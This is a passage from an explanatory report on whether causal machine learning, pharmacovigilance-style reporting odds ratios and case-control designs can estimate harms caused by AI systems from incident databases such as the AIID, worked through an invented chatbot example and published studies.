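Ahrens and colleagues tested these estimators with data modelled on 9,915 observations from a study of how access to a 401(k), an American workplace pension, affects household savings. They set the true effect at about $6,889 and ran 10,000 simulations.

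| Method | Average error | 95% intervals that contained the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly robust, with cross-fitting (DML) | $47 | 94.5% |
| Doubly robust, without cross-fitting | $142 | 91.1% |
| Outcome model alone, with cross-fitting | $595 | 83.4% |
| Exposure model alone, with cross-fitting | $756 | 85.1% |

The single-model methods did worse even though their intervals used the actual spread of the estimates across the simulations, which a real analyst would not know.

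An average effect doesn't show whether only some people are at risk. Causal forests, which Stefan Wager and Susan Athey introduced in a 2018 article, estimate how the effect varies with people's characteristics. A causal tree divides people into groups in which the exposure has different effects, whereas an ordinary decision tree divides them by level of risk. Each causal tree uses one part of the data to choose the groups and another to measure the effects, because a large difference in the first part may be due to chance. The forest averages many such trees. If the chatbot doubled the risk for vulnerable people only, a causal forest with enough data would find about 10 extra crises per 1,000 among them and none among the rest.

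Causal forests require unconfoundedness too. If vulnerability is unmeasured and more common among young people, a forest may make a harmless chatbot appear especially dangerous to them.

### When vulnerability is not in the data

Suppose the analyst knows only who used the chatbot and who had a crisis, plus some facts unrelated to vulnerability. The best prediction of exposure is then 0.5 for everyone, and the best prediction of the outcome is 2.125 crises per 1,000. The residuals give a difference of 1.35 per 1,000 and a relative risk of about 1.93. Every learner would return roughly this answer, because the data contain no pattern that a better learner could use to improve it.

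With all two million people in the study, the 95% confidence interval for the number of crises the chatbot causes would run from about 1,220 to 1,480, even though the true number is zero. Checks of predictive accuracy would not reveal the mistake, because the predictions are as accurate as the data allow.

Adjusting for a partly measured confounder removes only part of the bias. If medical records identify half of the vulnerable people among both users and non-users, adjusting for this recorded vulnerability lowers the relative risk to 1.41. An analyst could easily mistake the remaining 41% increase in risk for the effect of the chatbot.

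DML can handle hundreds of variables, but giving the learner every available variable is risky. A longer list is more likely to include a proxy for vulnerability, but it is also more likely to include variables that make the estimate worse.

### Bad controls

A bad control is a variable that introduces bias when the analyst adjusts for it. Many bad controls are consequences of the exposure or the harm. Press coverage is an obvious example in research on AI incidents, because journalists are more likely to cover a case if someone came to harm or a chatbot was involved.

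Suppose journalists cover 10% of crises among users and 2% among non-users. The analyst has measured vulnerability and would correctly find a relative risk of 1, but also controls for press coverage. Among people with no coverage, the comparison leaves out 10% of users' crises and only 2% of non-users' crises. The relative risk is therefore 0.92, and the harmless chatbot seems to protect people. Controlling for lawsuits would bias the estimate even more, since anyone suing the chatbot's maker over a crisis has normally both used the chatbot and had the crisis.

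Other bad controls lie on the path from exposure to harm. If a chatbot harms people by drawing them away from their friends, an analyst who compares only people with equally active social lives will miss that harm. If a hidden factor, such as a slow decline in health, affects both social life and the risk of a crisis, the analyst can't use this comparison to measure even the harm that the chatbot does in other ways.

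*Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection* (Hünermund, Louw and Caspi, 2021) measured how much such variables can bias DML estimates. It simulated datasets of 1,000 observations with 100 possible controls and a true direct effect of 1, and used the lasso to choose which controls to include. When the relevant controls were confounders, the average bias was zero. The table shows the bias with two kinds of bad control.

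| Number of bad controls among the 100 | Not affected by exposure, but sharing hidden causes with both exposure and outcome | Affected by exposure, and sharing a hidden cause with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.054 | −0.134 |
| 10 | −0.120 | −0.534 |
| 50 | −0.134 | −0.728 |

With ten bad controls of the kind in the right-hand column, DML underestimated the effect by more than half. With only one, it underestimated the effect by 13%. DML selects variables that predict the exposure or the outcome, and bad controls often predict them very well. With ten bad controls of the kind in the middle column, DML typically selected all ten, while a plain lasso that selected variables only for predicting the outcome chose about five. The two methods had almost identical bias.

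The middle column also shows why it isn't enough to adjust only for variables recorded before the exposure. Suppose people subscribe to a mental health newsletter either because they love new technology or because mental illness runs in the family. Technology lovers are more likely to use the chatbot, and people with a family history are more likely to have a crisis, but the newsletter affects neither chatbot use nor crises. Among subscribers, those who don't love technology are especially likely to have a family history. Adjusting for the newsletter therefore creates a link between avoiding the chatbot and having a crisis, even if the subscriptions all began years before the chatbot came out.

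Hünermund and colleagues also tested DML on real data about the pay gap between American men and women from 1981 to 2011. The original researchers had deliberately left out marital status, which may share hidden causes with wages. When DML was allowed to consider marital status, it selected it in all six years of data, and the estimated gap was on average 10.6% larger than in the original type of regression. Because the true gap is unknown, this result shows that including marital status changes the estimate, but not how much it biases it.

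Their simulations are stylised, with bad controls strongly related to the exposure, so the sizes of the biases will not carry over to chatbots. But an analyst studying chatbots still has to give a causal reason for including each control, which is hard to do for hundreds of them. Hünermund and colleagues see DML as most useful for finding the right functional form for a short list of well-chosen confounders.

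### Using text as a confounder

Some of the most useful information about a person's vulnerability may appear only in the incident narrative, which might mention that a victim was 14, had recently lost a parent or had stopped taking medication. A language model can convert this text into an embedding, a long list of numbers in which similar texts have similar values, and the analyst can use these numbers as X. Ahrens and colleagues did this with task descriptions on Mechanical Turk, whose wording gives clues to how difficult each task is.

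However, an embedding compresses the text and may drop the important part. *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) derives the resulting bias in the estimate. Compression can worsen the prediction of the outcome and distort the weights that make exposed and unexposed people comparable. The bias is the average product of these two errors. There is no bias if the embedding preserves everything relevant to predicting the outcome or everything relevant to the weights, even if it discards most of the text.

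An embedding that blurs whether someone has been bereaved causes a problem only if bereavement affects both chatbot use and the risk of a crisis. Choosing the embedding that best predicts crises controls the error in predicting crises, but that embedding may still lose information about who uses the chatbot. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues therefore suggest one approach in which the analyst chooses one embedding for the outcome and another for the weights, and uses both together. If the analyst tunes them on a separate part of the data, the usual confidence intervals remain valid for the effect adjusted for those embeddings. Setting that part aside increases standard errors by a factor of about 1.1 if it is a fifth of the sample and 1.4 if it is half.

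The researchers applied their methods to 186,335 weekly price changes for clothes and shoes on Amazon to estimate how demand responds to price. Their estimate was −1.137 when they controlled for product descriptions, −1.163 when they controlled for photographs, and −1.167 when they controlled for conventional attributes such as brand. The close agreement is encouraging, but all three sets of controls could omit the same confounder. Researchers also can't reliably check from an embedding alone whether it has kept enough information, because that would require learning from the full text, which the embedding was meant to avoid.

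Incident narratives pose a further problem because people write them after the harm. A news story about a death linked to a chatbot reveals both the exposure and the outcome, so its embedding is a bad control. Deleting the chatbot's name would not be enough, because the reporter already knew about the death when choosing which details of the victim's life to include. Doctors' notes from before the person first used the chatbot would be much safer to adjust for, if the analyst could get them for non-users as well.

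### How strong would a missing confounder have to be?

No analyst can be sure of having measured every confounder. Sensitivity analysis instead estimates how strong a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion. For a relative risk, the simplest tool is the E-value, which the epidemiologists Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed in 2017. For a relative risk RR above 1, it is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

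For a relative risk of 1.93, the E-value is about 3.3. This means a missing confounder could explain away the whole association if it were 3.3 times as common among users as among non-users and also multiplied the risk of a crisis by 3.3. If one of these ratios is smaller, the other has to be larger.

Vulnerability exceeds both thresholds. It is 4 times as common among users and multiplies the risk by 10. A confounder that is a times as common among users and multiplies the risk by b can produce a relative risk of at most ab/(a + b − 1), which here is 40/13, or about 3.1. This bound can't exceed a, however large b is, so vulnerability couldn't produce a relative risk above 4 even if it multiplied the risk by more than 10.

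How reassuring an E-value of 3.3 is depends on the subject. Few things are 3.3 times as common among people who take one brand of aspirin as among people who take another, but loneliness or depression might well be that much more common among people who confide in a chatbot late at night than among people who don't.

Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, developed a sensitivity analysis that works with DML and covers many kinds of causal effect. As Aradillas Fernández and colleagues restate it, the bias is the product of four numbers:

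bias = ρ × C<sub>Y</sub> × C<sub>D</sub> × S

The analyst can estimate the scale S from the data. The square of C<sub>Y</sub> is the share of the unexplained variation in the outcome that the missing confounder would explain. The square of C<sub>D</sub> is the proportion by which the confounder would increase the average squared weight in the doubly robust formula. The last factor, ρ, is the correlation between the confounder's two influences and lies between −1 and 1. The analyst has to judge how large C<sub>Y</sub>, C<sub>D</sub> and ρ could plausibly be, and the formula then gives a range for the true effect.

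In the invented example, S is 0.092. Vulnerability would increase the average squared weight by 7.7%, but it would explain only 0.4% of the variation in crises. With ρ at its maximum, the bias could be as large as 1.6 crises per 1,000, which is enough to account for the false effect of 1.35.

Vulnerability multiplies the risk of a crisis by ten and is responsible for the entire estimate, but an analyst might well dismiss it because it explains only 0.4% of the variation. Its share is small because crises are rare. Even among vulnerable people, 99% have no crisis in a given year, so knowing who is vulnerable does little to predict who will have one. For rare harms, the risk ratios used in the E-value are probably easier to judge than shares of variation.

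Analysts can also use a "robustness value", the share of the variation in both the outcome and the weights that a missing confounder would have to account for to overturn a conclusion. The value is only about 1.5% for the false effect in the example. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues calculated a value of 13.2% for the conclusion in the Amazon study that demand is elastic, meaning that a price rise reduces sales more than proportionally.

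They judged how plausible such a confounder was by deleting information they had. Removing the photographs and attributes made the predictions slightly worse, and an unrecorded confounder would have to matter about 20 times as much as these did to overturn the conclusion. A researcher studying chatbots could do the same with psychiatric prescriptions, for example. If deleting them changed the estimate greatly, it would be hard to argue that the unrecorded parts of a person's mental health didn't matter.

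## Can these methods be applied to incident reports alone?

Causal machine learning compares people who used a system with people who did not, and it needs to see the unharmed as well as the harmed. In the invented example, the two million people fall into four groups:

| | Had a crisis | Had no crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,800 (some are in the database) | 997,200 (EMPTY in the database) |
| Non-users | 1,450 (EMPTY in the database) | 998,550 (EMPTY in the database) |

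An incident database can include only people in the top left group, users who had a crisis, and only if someone reported the crisis. It leaves out non-users because their crises involve no AI system, and users who stayed well because there was nothing to report. The AIID also accepts near misses, but a few of these cannot replace a sample of ordinary users.

Suppose an analyst runs DML on 500 of these records. Everyone in the data is a user who had a crisis, so the best prediction of both exposure and outcome is 1, whatever a person's age or medical history. All the residuals are then zero, and no slope can be fitted because every point lies in the same place. The doubly robust formula also fails, because it would divide by zero for every person. No choice of learner can fix this complete lack of overlap.

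More records would not help. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a paper from April 2026, counted 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. If either collection grew a hundredfold, every new entry would still belong in the top left cell. The paper also argues that so many harms go unreported that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. This may be true of harms that involved an AI system, but the argument does not extend to harms that a system caused. In the example, the chatbot caused no crises, so a database that wrongly included even one would overstate the number the chatbot caused.

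The analyst could try using other AI systems as the comparison, since the database covers hundreds of them. Exposure would then vary between records, but the outcome would vary only in the kind of harm, because everyone in the database was harmed or nearly harmed.

### Comparing reports with one another

Drug regulators have worked with data like this for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration's Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) collects reports of suspected side effects from drug companies, health professionals and patients. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* that FAERS covers only people who took a drug and has limited information on how many others took it. Analysts therefore look for drugs for which an unusually large share of the reports are about one side effect.

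One of the simplest measures is the reporting odds ratio. The table applies it to an imaginary database of 1,000 AI incidents.

| | Mental health crises | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | a = 40 | b = 60 |
| All other AI systems | c = 60 | d = 840 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a/b)/(c/d), or ad/bc, which here is 9.3. Its 95% confidence interval is

exp[ln(ad/bc) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

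and runs from 5.8 to 15.1. Crises are clearly overrepresented among the chatbot's incidents, and a drug regulator might call this a signal, meaning a reason to investigate.

Researchers set their own thresholds for a signal. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025) looked for drugs linked to a severe breakdown of muscle. It required the whole confidence interval to lie above 1, a p-value below 0.01 after correction for the number of drugs tested, and more than 100 reports of the condition for the drug. The chatbot's 40 crises would not meet the last requirement.

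Small counts can produce very high ratios of observed to expected reports. Tan and colleagues give the example of a drug with one report of a side effect where only 0.01 would be expected, a ratio of 100. A simple Bayesian method, which pulls extreme values towards typical ones, reduces this to about 2.9. AI incident data would probably need the same treatment, since a newly launched system may have only one or two incidents. An analyst who tests every system against every kind of harm will also find some high ratios by chance.

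Even with plenty of data, the reporting odds ratio doesn't measure risk, because the table leaves out the number of users and the ratio depends on the chatbot's other harms. If its maker prevented half of those other harms, b would fall to 30 and the ratio would double to 18.7, even though users had as many crises as before. If every kind of harm became three times as common among the chatbot's users, the ratio would stay at 9.3.

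The choice of comparison matters just as much. Robotaxis and hiring software don't hold long conversations with lonely people, so almost any chatbot will have a high ratio compared with them. Suppose other chatbots account for 50 of the 60 crises in the second row and 75 of the 840 other harms. Using only those chatbots as the comparison gives a reporting odds ratio of exactly 1, which means there is no signal.

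AI incident counts have an extra weakness because they depend on how editors tag each entry. Atherton and McGregor warn that a company's high count may reflect its broad range of products or past overtagging, and that merging two tags can change a total without any new incident.

Tan and colleagues conclude that underreporting, confounding and the lack of proper controls rule out causal inference from such data, so the data can show only associations between drugs and side effects. A reporting odds ratio could still be useful for AI incidents, because it is easy to compute and might direct an investigator to a system that deserves a proper study.

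### Bringing in people from outside

An analyst can learn more by adding information about people who never filed a report. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a database of complaints about a single system, such as a program that decides on loans. The paper assumes the database's administrator knows what share of the people who dealt with the system belongs to each group. Suppose teenagers are 10% of a chatbot's users but file 17.5% of the reports of harm, which is 1.75 times their share. If teenagers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per actual harm as users in general, their risk of harm must be at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average.

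In data on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, the method found groups already known to be at higher risk. Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude accident catalogues like the AIID, which don't record individual experiences of one specific system. They also compare groups of users with each other. Teenagers might have 1.4 times the average risk of a crisis even if they had never opened the chatbot, so a regulator can't determine from the result whether the chatbot is to blame.

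That requires non-users. Researchers who study rare diseases often get them by starting with people who have already come to harm, called cases, and finding out how many had been exposed. *Causal inference under outcome-based sampling with monotonicity assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2021) analyses two versions of this approach. A case-control study compares the cases with people who did not come to harm. A case-population study compares them with a sample of the whole population, without needing to know which members of that sample came to harm.

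Both versions produce an odds ratio, which is the odds of exposure among the cases divided by the odds in the comparison group. The odds of exposure are the number of exposed people per unexposed person. In an example from Jun and Lee, 70% of cases and 10% of non-cases are exposed, and 1% of the population are cases. The case-control odds ratio is (0.7/0.3)/(0.1/0.9), or 21.

The relative risk in this example is slightly lower. In a population of 100,000, there are 10,600 exposed people, of whom 700 come to harm, and 89,400 unexposed people, of whom 300 do. The rates are 6.6% and 0.34%, and the first is 19.7 times the second. (Jun and Lee put the gap between the two measures at about 1.4, using a linear approximation. The exact gap is 1.3.)

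A case-population study gives the relative risk directly. Since 10.6% of the whole population is exposed, the relative risk is (0.7/0.3)/(0.106/0.894) = 19.7. The case-control figure only approximates the relative risk, and the approximation gets worse as harm becomes more common. An analyst who knew only that harm affects at most 5% of people could narrow the relative risk to between 15.6 and 21.

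In the invented example, users account for 2,800 of the 4,250 crises, or 65.9%, and make up 50% of the population. The case-population odds ratio is therefore (0.659/0.341)/(0.5/0.5), or 1.93, which equals the relative risk from the complete table. The analyst can calculate it without knowing who stayed well or how common crises are.

This approach also needs far fewer people than a random sample. With 1,000 crises and 1,000 randomly chosen members of the public, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.6 to 2.3. Even a random sample of 10,000 people would include too few crises to show a difference between users and non-users.

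However, a relative risk alone doesn't give the number of extra crises. Jun and Lee show that the analyst must also know how common the harm is in the population to calculate that number, whichever version of the study produced the data.

The chatbot is harmless, so the figure of 1.93 still reflects confounding by vulnerability. But the analyst can now adjust for vulnerability if both samples record it. Among vulnerable people, users account for 80% of the crises and 80% of the population. Among everyone else, both figures are 45.7%. The odds ratio is therefore 1 in each group, which is correct.

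When there are many confounders, Jun and Lee use flexible logistic regression to predict exposure twice, once among the cases and once in the comparison sample. The difference between the two predictions, in log odds, is the log odds ratio for people with given characteristics. Causal machine learning could then be applied, on the usual condition that no important confounder is missing.

### Where the cases have to come from

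These methods work only if the investigator collects cases without regard to AI use. Cases taken from the AI Incident Database (AIID) would all involve an AI system, because the database includes only incidents that do. The odds of exposure among the cases would then be infinite, and every system in the database would look infinitely dangerous, even a harmless chatbot.

Suitable cases could come from hospital admissions, coroners' files or police crash reports, which record an event whether or not an AI system was involved. Jun and Lee use a study of gangs as an illustration, and its cases were selected in a similar way. The study combines a survey of drug traffickers in Rio de Janeiro with the 2000 Brazilian census to test whether being out of school leads young people into trafficking. The survey looked for gang members whether or not they had left school.

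The investigator must then find out whether each person in crisis had used the chatbot before the crisis, and must use the same method for the comparison sample. Suppose investigators search the phones of people who had a crisis but send everyone else a questionnaire, and one user in ten doesn't admit to using the chatbot. Users would appear to be 45% of the population instead of 50%, and the odds ratio would rise from 1.93 to 2.36.

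Researchers could still use an incident database's narratives to decide which harms to look for and which questions to ask. But the people described there can't be the study's cases unless they also appear in a source that includes people regardless of whether they used AI.

### Bounds without unconfoundedness

Hospital files won't record everything that makes a person vulnerable. Jun and Lee show how much an analyst can still learn by replacing unconfoundedness with two assumptions about direction.

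Monotone treatment response means that exposure never prevents the harm, so anyone who would have a crisis without the chatbot would also have one with it. Monotone treatment selection means that users would be at least as likely as non-users to have a crisis if both groups had the chatbot, and also if neither did. Under these assumptions, the true relative risk lies between 1 and the odds ratio. The first assumption rules out values below 1. Under the second, comparing users with non-users can overstate the chatbot's effect but not understate it, so the true relative risk can't exceed the odds ratio.

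In the invented example, the range is 1 to 1.93, which contains the true value of 1 even though the analyst never measured vulnerability. If the data included vulnerability, the odds ratio in each group would be 1 and the range would shrink to a single point.

The lower limit comes from an assumption, so this method can never show that a chatbot is harmful, but it can put an upper limit on how harmful the chatbot might be. In the Brazilian data, the upper limit was that being out of school made a young person about 15 times as likely to join a gang, which excludes very little. Jun and Lee's other application was more informative. Using data on students in Pakistan, they found that going to a private school less than doubled the chance of entering a very selective university.

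Monotone selection seems plausible for a companion chatbot if people in distress are the ones who seek it out. Monotone response is harder to defend, because a chatbot that persuades some users to call a doctor prevents crises as well as causing them. If it prevented more crises than it caused, the true relative risk would be below 1 and outside the range.

The selection assumption can fail too. In the version of the example where users are the less vulnerable group, the chatbot raises everyone's risk by half, but the relative risk in the data is 0.78. The range would then run from 1 to 0.78, which is impossible, so the analyst would know that an assumption was wrong. But a smaller difference in vulnerability might give an odds ratio of 1.2 when the true relative risk was 1.5, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the data.

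### Proposals and attempts

In February 2026, Srivastava and Sah proposed a research design for incident data in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. They divide the expected loss from a decision into three factors: the chance that the system fails, the chance that a failure leads to harm, and the average loss when harm occurs. The second factor depends on automation, which they measure on a scale from 0 to 1 according to who makes the decision, how easily a person can override it, and how quickly anyone would notice a failure. They want to know how much more often failures lead to harm as automation increases.

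Companies that automate heavily may differ from others in risk tolerance, size and how closely regulators watch them. Srivastava and Sah suggest three ways to address this confounding. One is to use an instrument, something that affects harm only by changing automation, such as the arrival of a cloud machine learning service in a new country. That condition looks hard to meet because the service might also bring in inexperienced companies and new customers.

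A regression discontinuity would use a cut-off in the rules. If a bank must send every loan above $10,000 to a human reviewer, loans of $9,900 and $10,100 should be similar except for the review, so a difference in harm between them would probably be due to automation. Srivastava and Sah suggest the EU AI Act's risk categories as another cut-off. But the Act mostly classifies systems as high-risk by their use, and it is not obvious which systems would be just above or just below the cut-off.

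The remaining design, difference-in-differences, would compare changes in harm between places that began to require human oversight at different times. It assumes that harm would have followed the same trend in each place without the requirement.

All three designs need data on decisions that went well. An analyst can't compare the two kinds of loan using only a list of loans that went badly. Srivastava and Sah therefore ask for data on the whole population of deployments from which the incidents came. They also ask for more than 500 incidents, including at least 75 from systems with little automation, and calculate that this sample would give a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference in risk. Experts would have to code the level of automation by hand, because the AIID has no field for it.

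Srivastava and Sah leave the estimation to future work. They illustrate the approach with Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012, but they assumed the probabilities used to predict the savings from better oversight. Even a successful study of this kind would measure the effect of automation across many systems, and a regulator could not use that figure to judge one deployment.

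A limited search of preprints and the web in December 2026 found no study that had applied causal machine learning to a public AI incident database or computed a reporting odds ratio from one. The survey by Sidhu and colleagues describes research that reconstructs the causes of single incidents, sometimes using a language model to propose possible causes, and research that looks for patterns across many incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), for example, examines how responsibility is assigned after AI harms. As Sidhu and colleagues describe it, none of the work in the survey estimates how much harm a deployment caused.

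The closest attempt is *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether the number of incidents in the AIID changed after notable events. For deepfakes, it adjusted the monthly counts for media attention, measured by Google searches, and for exposure, measured by the popularity of eight deepfake tools on GitHub. It then compared the three months before each of 22 laws, policies and other milestones with the three months after.

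The adjusted figure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020, and rose by almost as much after Facebook launched a contest to improve deepfake detection in December 2019. Both changes were statistically significant, but Abraham and colleagues call the results descriptive because other events could have caused the changes. The AIID was also gaining only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month at the time, so the six months around TikTok's update would typically contain one or two.

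For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could check the database against the collision reports that California requires from companies testing autonomous vehicles. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. None of the 17 events they tested, from fatal crashes to new regulations, was followed by a statistically significant change in AIID incidents.

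One of those events was the withdrawal of the robotaxi company Cruise, which suspended its operations in October 2023. Its collisions in the California records dropped to almost zero, but the average number of self-driving incidents in the AIID rose slightly over the next six months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in media coverage.

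## What does selective reporting do to the estimates, and can it be corrected?

Every entry in the AIID depends on people noticing a harm and writing about it, so the number of recorded self-driving incidents could rise even after Cruise's cars were taken out of service. A harm has to pass six steps to become an incident record, and different harms drop out at each step. The table follows the 2,800 crises among chatbot users in the invented example through these steps. The shares that pass each step are also invented, and they multiply to a reporting probability of 2%.

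| Step | What has to happen | Share that passes | Crises left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Somebody notices the harm | 100% | 2,800 |
| Recognition | Somebody connects it with an AI system | 40% | 1,120 |
| Recording | Somebody writes it down | 50% | 560 |
| Disclosure | The account becomes public | 20% | 112 |
| Capture | An editor or a web crawler finds it | 50% | 56 |
| Scope | It fits the rules of the database or study | 100% | 56 |

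Some harms are less obvious than a crisis and are visible only in statistics. In 2020, researchers found that speech recognition systems from five large companies had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Any one speaker would have noticed only a bad transcript. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) includes this finding among 9,001 incidents gathered from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor.

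Another of their incidents shows that a harm is recorded as an AI incident only if someone recognizes the system's role. In December 2018, 24 Amazon workers in New Jersey went to hospital after a can of bear repellent burst in their warehouse. Officials traced the puncture to an automated machine. If nobody had looked into the cause, this would have been recorded as an ordinary workplace accident. A chatbot's role in a person's crisis may likewise go unnoticed if the family never opens the chat history.

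Companies could record many of the harms that outsiders miss, but they have a legal reason not to. McGregor (2026) points out in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that people suing a company can obtain its written accounts of what went wrong. McGregor, who founded the AIID, says that many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without being labeled as harms.

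Companies rarely disclose incidents to investors either. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 companies listed in the United States and searched the companies' annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident. The companies identified only 4 of the incidents (1.3%). For 3 more, they mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence without properly describing the incident. For 278, they offered only general language about a related technology or harm, and they said nothing relevant about the other 22. To check the search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found no missed disclosures.

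The disclosed cases tended to involve large sums, such as reported losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' Cruise, or formal legal proceedings. The law did not necessarily require companies to disclose the other cases. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar disclosure rate in a larger sample, in which companies reported 33 of 1,901 incidents (1.7%).

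Both studies start from incidents that were already public, so neither percentage measures the probability that a harm is reported to the AIID. The studies do suggest that a harm known only to the company will probably stay out of the record. Disclosure also varies with the kind of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation.

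Which incidents a database records depends on its sources and contributors. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They had removed duplicates, so these figures don't include every such incident each database recorded, but the differences are still large. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, a handful of people have each submitted hundreds of reports to the AIID, and the most active are current or former editors. News-based databases are also more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or diffuse harms.

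Finally, analysts exclude some incidents under their own rules. Chincholikar and Chawla started with 1,389 incidents and excluded 243 because they involved private companies. This matters a great deal because Allmendinger and colleagues link OpenAI, which is private, to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Another 398 named only individuals or generic actors such as "scammers", so they are very hard to attribute to one organisation's deployment.

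### What a count measures

The number of harms in a record is the product of three quantities:

recorded count = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

For the chatbot's users, the expected number of recorded crises is 1,000,000 × 0.0028 × 0.02, or 56. It would rise to 112 if either the number of users, the danger to each user or the share of crises recorded doubled, so we can't tell from the count alone which one changed.

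Dividing each group's count by its exposure leaves the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability. If h₁ and p₁ are these two quantities for users, and h₀ and p₀ are the same quantities for non-users, then

observed relative risk = (h₁ × p₁)/(h₀ × p₀) = (h₁/h₀) × (p₁/p₀)

The observed relative risk therefore equals the relative risk in a complete record multiplied by the ratio of the reporting probabilities. Suppose a newspaper archive covers mental health crises of every kind, but a chatbot makes a crisis more newsworthy, so the archive includes 2% of users' crises and 0.1% of non-users'. The ratio is 20, so the observed relative risk is about 39 instead of 1.93.

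Adjusting for vulnerability would not solve the problem. Among vulnerable people, we would expect the archive to hold 40 crises from 200,000 users and 0.5 from 50,000 non-users, a relative risk of 20, and the relative risk is the same among everyone else. An analyst who measured the only confounder and adjusted for it perfectly would still conclude that a harmless chatbot multiplies the risk of a crisis by 20.

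Selective reporting can also bias the estimate downward. If a hiring program doubles the rate of unfair rejections, but applicants are only a fifth as likely to recognise and report one when software is responsible, the observed relative risk is 0.4.

### Separating harm from exposure

Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate exposure and harm separately in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. One test case was conversations in which Americans sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them.

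| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harmful conversations became more common, but use grew faster, so the harm per conversation fell. (The paper gives the last change as "3/1.7 = 0.55", with the fraction upside down.)

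Almost all of this comes from OpenAI's figures. In October 2025 the company reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to both years and to every major chatbot. They estimated from ChatGPT's user numbers and share of web traffic that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

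For the harmful share, they used OpenAI's tests of how well its models handled such conversations. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The table's 60% for 2024 is therefore an assumption, and the fall in 2025 follows from the later test results. An error in the 0.15% would change the exposure and the number of harmful conversations by the same proportion, so it would not affect the harmful share.

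The tests used conversations that OpenAI called "challenging", so models probably did better in ordinary ones. The direction of the trend could still be right if the tests were equally hard throughout. It is less certain that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace, and ChatGPT's share of users was falling, from around 80% to around 60%. Character-based companions, which are popular with teenagers, may have changed quite differently.

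Mengesha and colleagues call a trend "mitigating" when exposure rises and harm per exposure falls. Their simulation gave this classification a weight of 59%, against 10% for "escalating", where both rise, and 32% for "unclassifiable". The weights depend on rough judgements that the harm estimates might be wrong by a factor of 2 and the exposure estimates by a factor of 1.5. The weights only modestly support the conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation. The estimates also don't show whether fewer people hurt themselves, or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

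Raw database counts would have given a very different impression. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories that combined several events left one individual case in 2024 and four people harmed in 2025. The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but two of the 2025 entries covered very large groups, including the users in OpenAI's statement. Counting the people or conversations behind each entry gave an estimated increase in harm from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

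### Looking for phases instead of rates

Abraham and colleagues tried to make less demanding use of incident counts. Public health agencies often have to act on incomplete case numbers, so they judge what stage an outbreak has reached. The paper defines six such phases for a type of AI harm:

- no evidenced occurrence
- rare occurrence
- rapid expansion, without effective controls
- endemic and unmitigated, with a persistently high rate
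- endemic and mitigated, with controls visibly reducing the harm
- rare and mitigated

The method first corrects for reporting delay. Self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to reach the AIID, so the most recent months look safer than they were. It then adjusts the counts for exposure and, where necessary, media attention. Finally, it uses statistical procedures to test for lasting changes in the adjusted series, and assigns each month to a phase using rules based on the series' level and direction.

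Abraham and colleagues tested the AIID's coverage of self-driving cars against California's mandatory collision reports. They assigned each month a phase from each source separately, and the two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. Based on the AIID, 54% of months fell in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase, although companies had reported at least one collision in every month.

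For deepfakes, the adjusted series showed a lasting rise from March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The rise remained under many changes to the model's settings, but there was no complete record to check it against. Adjusting for Google searches could also remove part of the real trend. If people search for "deepfake" because deepfake fraud is spreading, the searches are a bad control.

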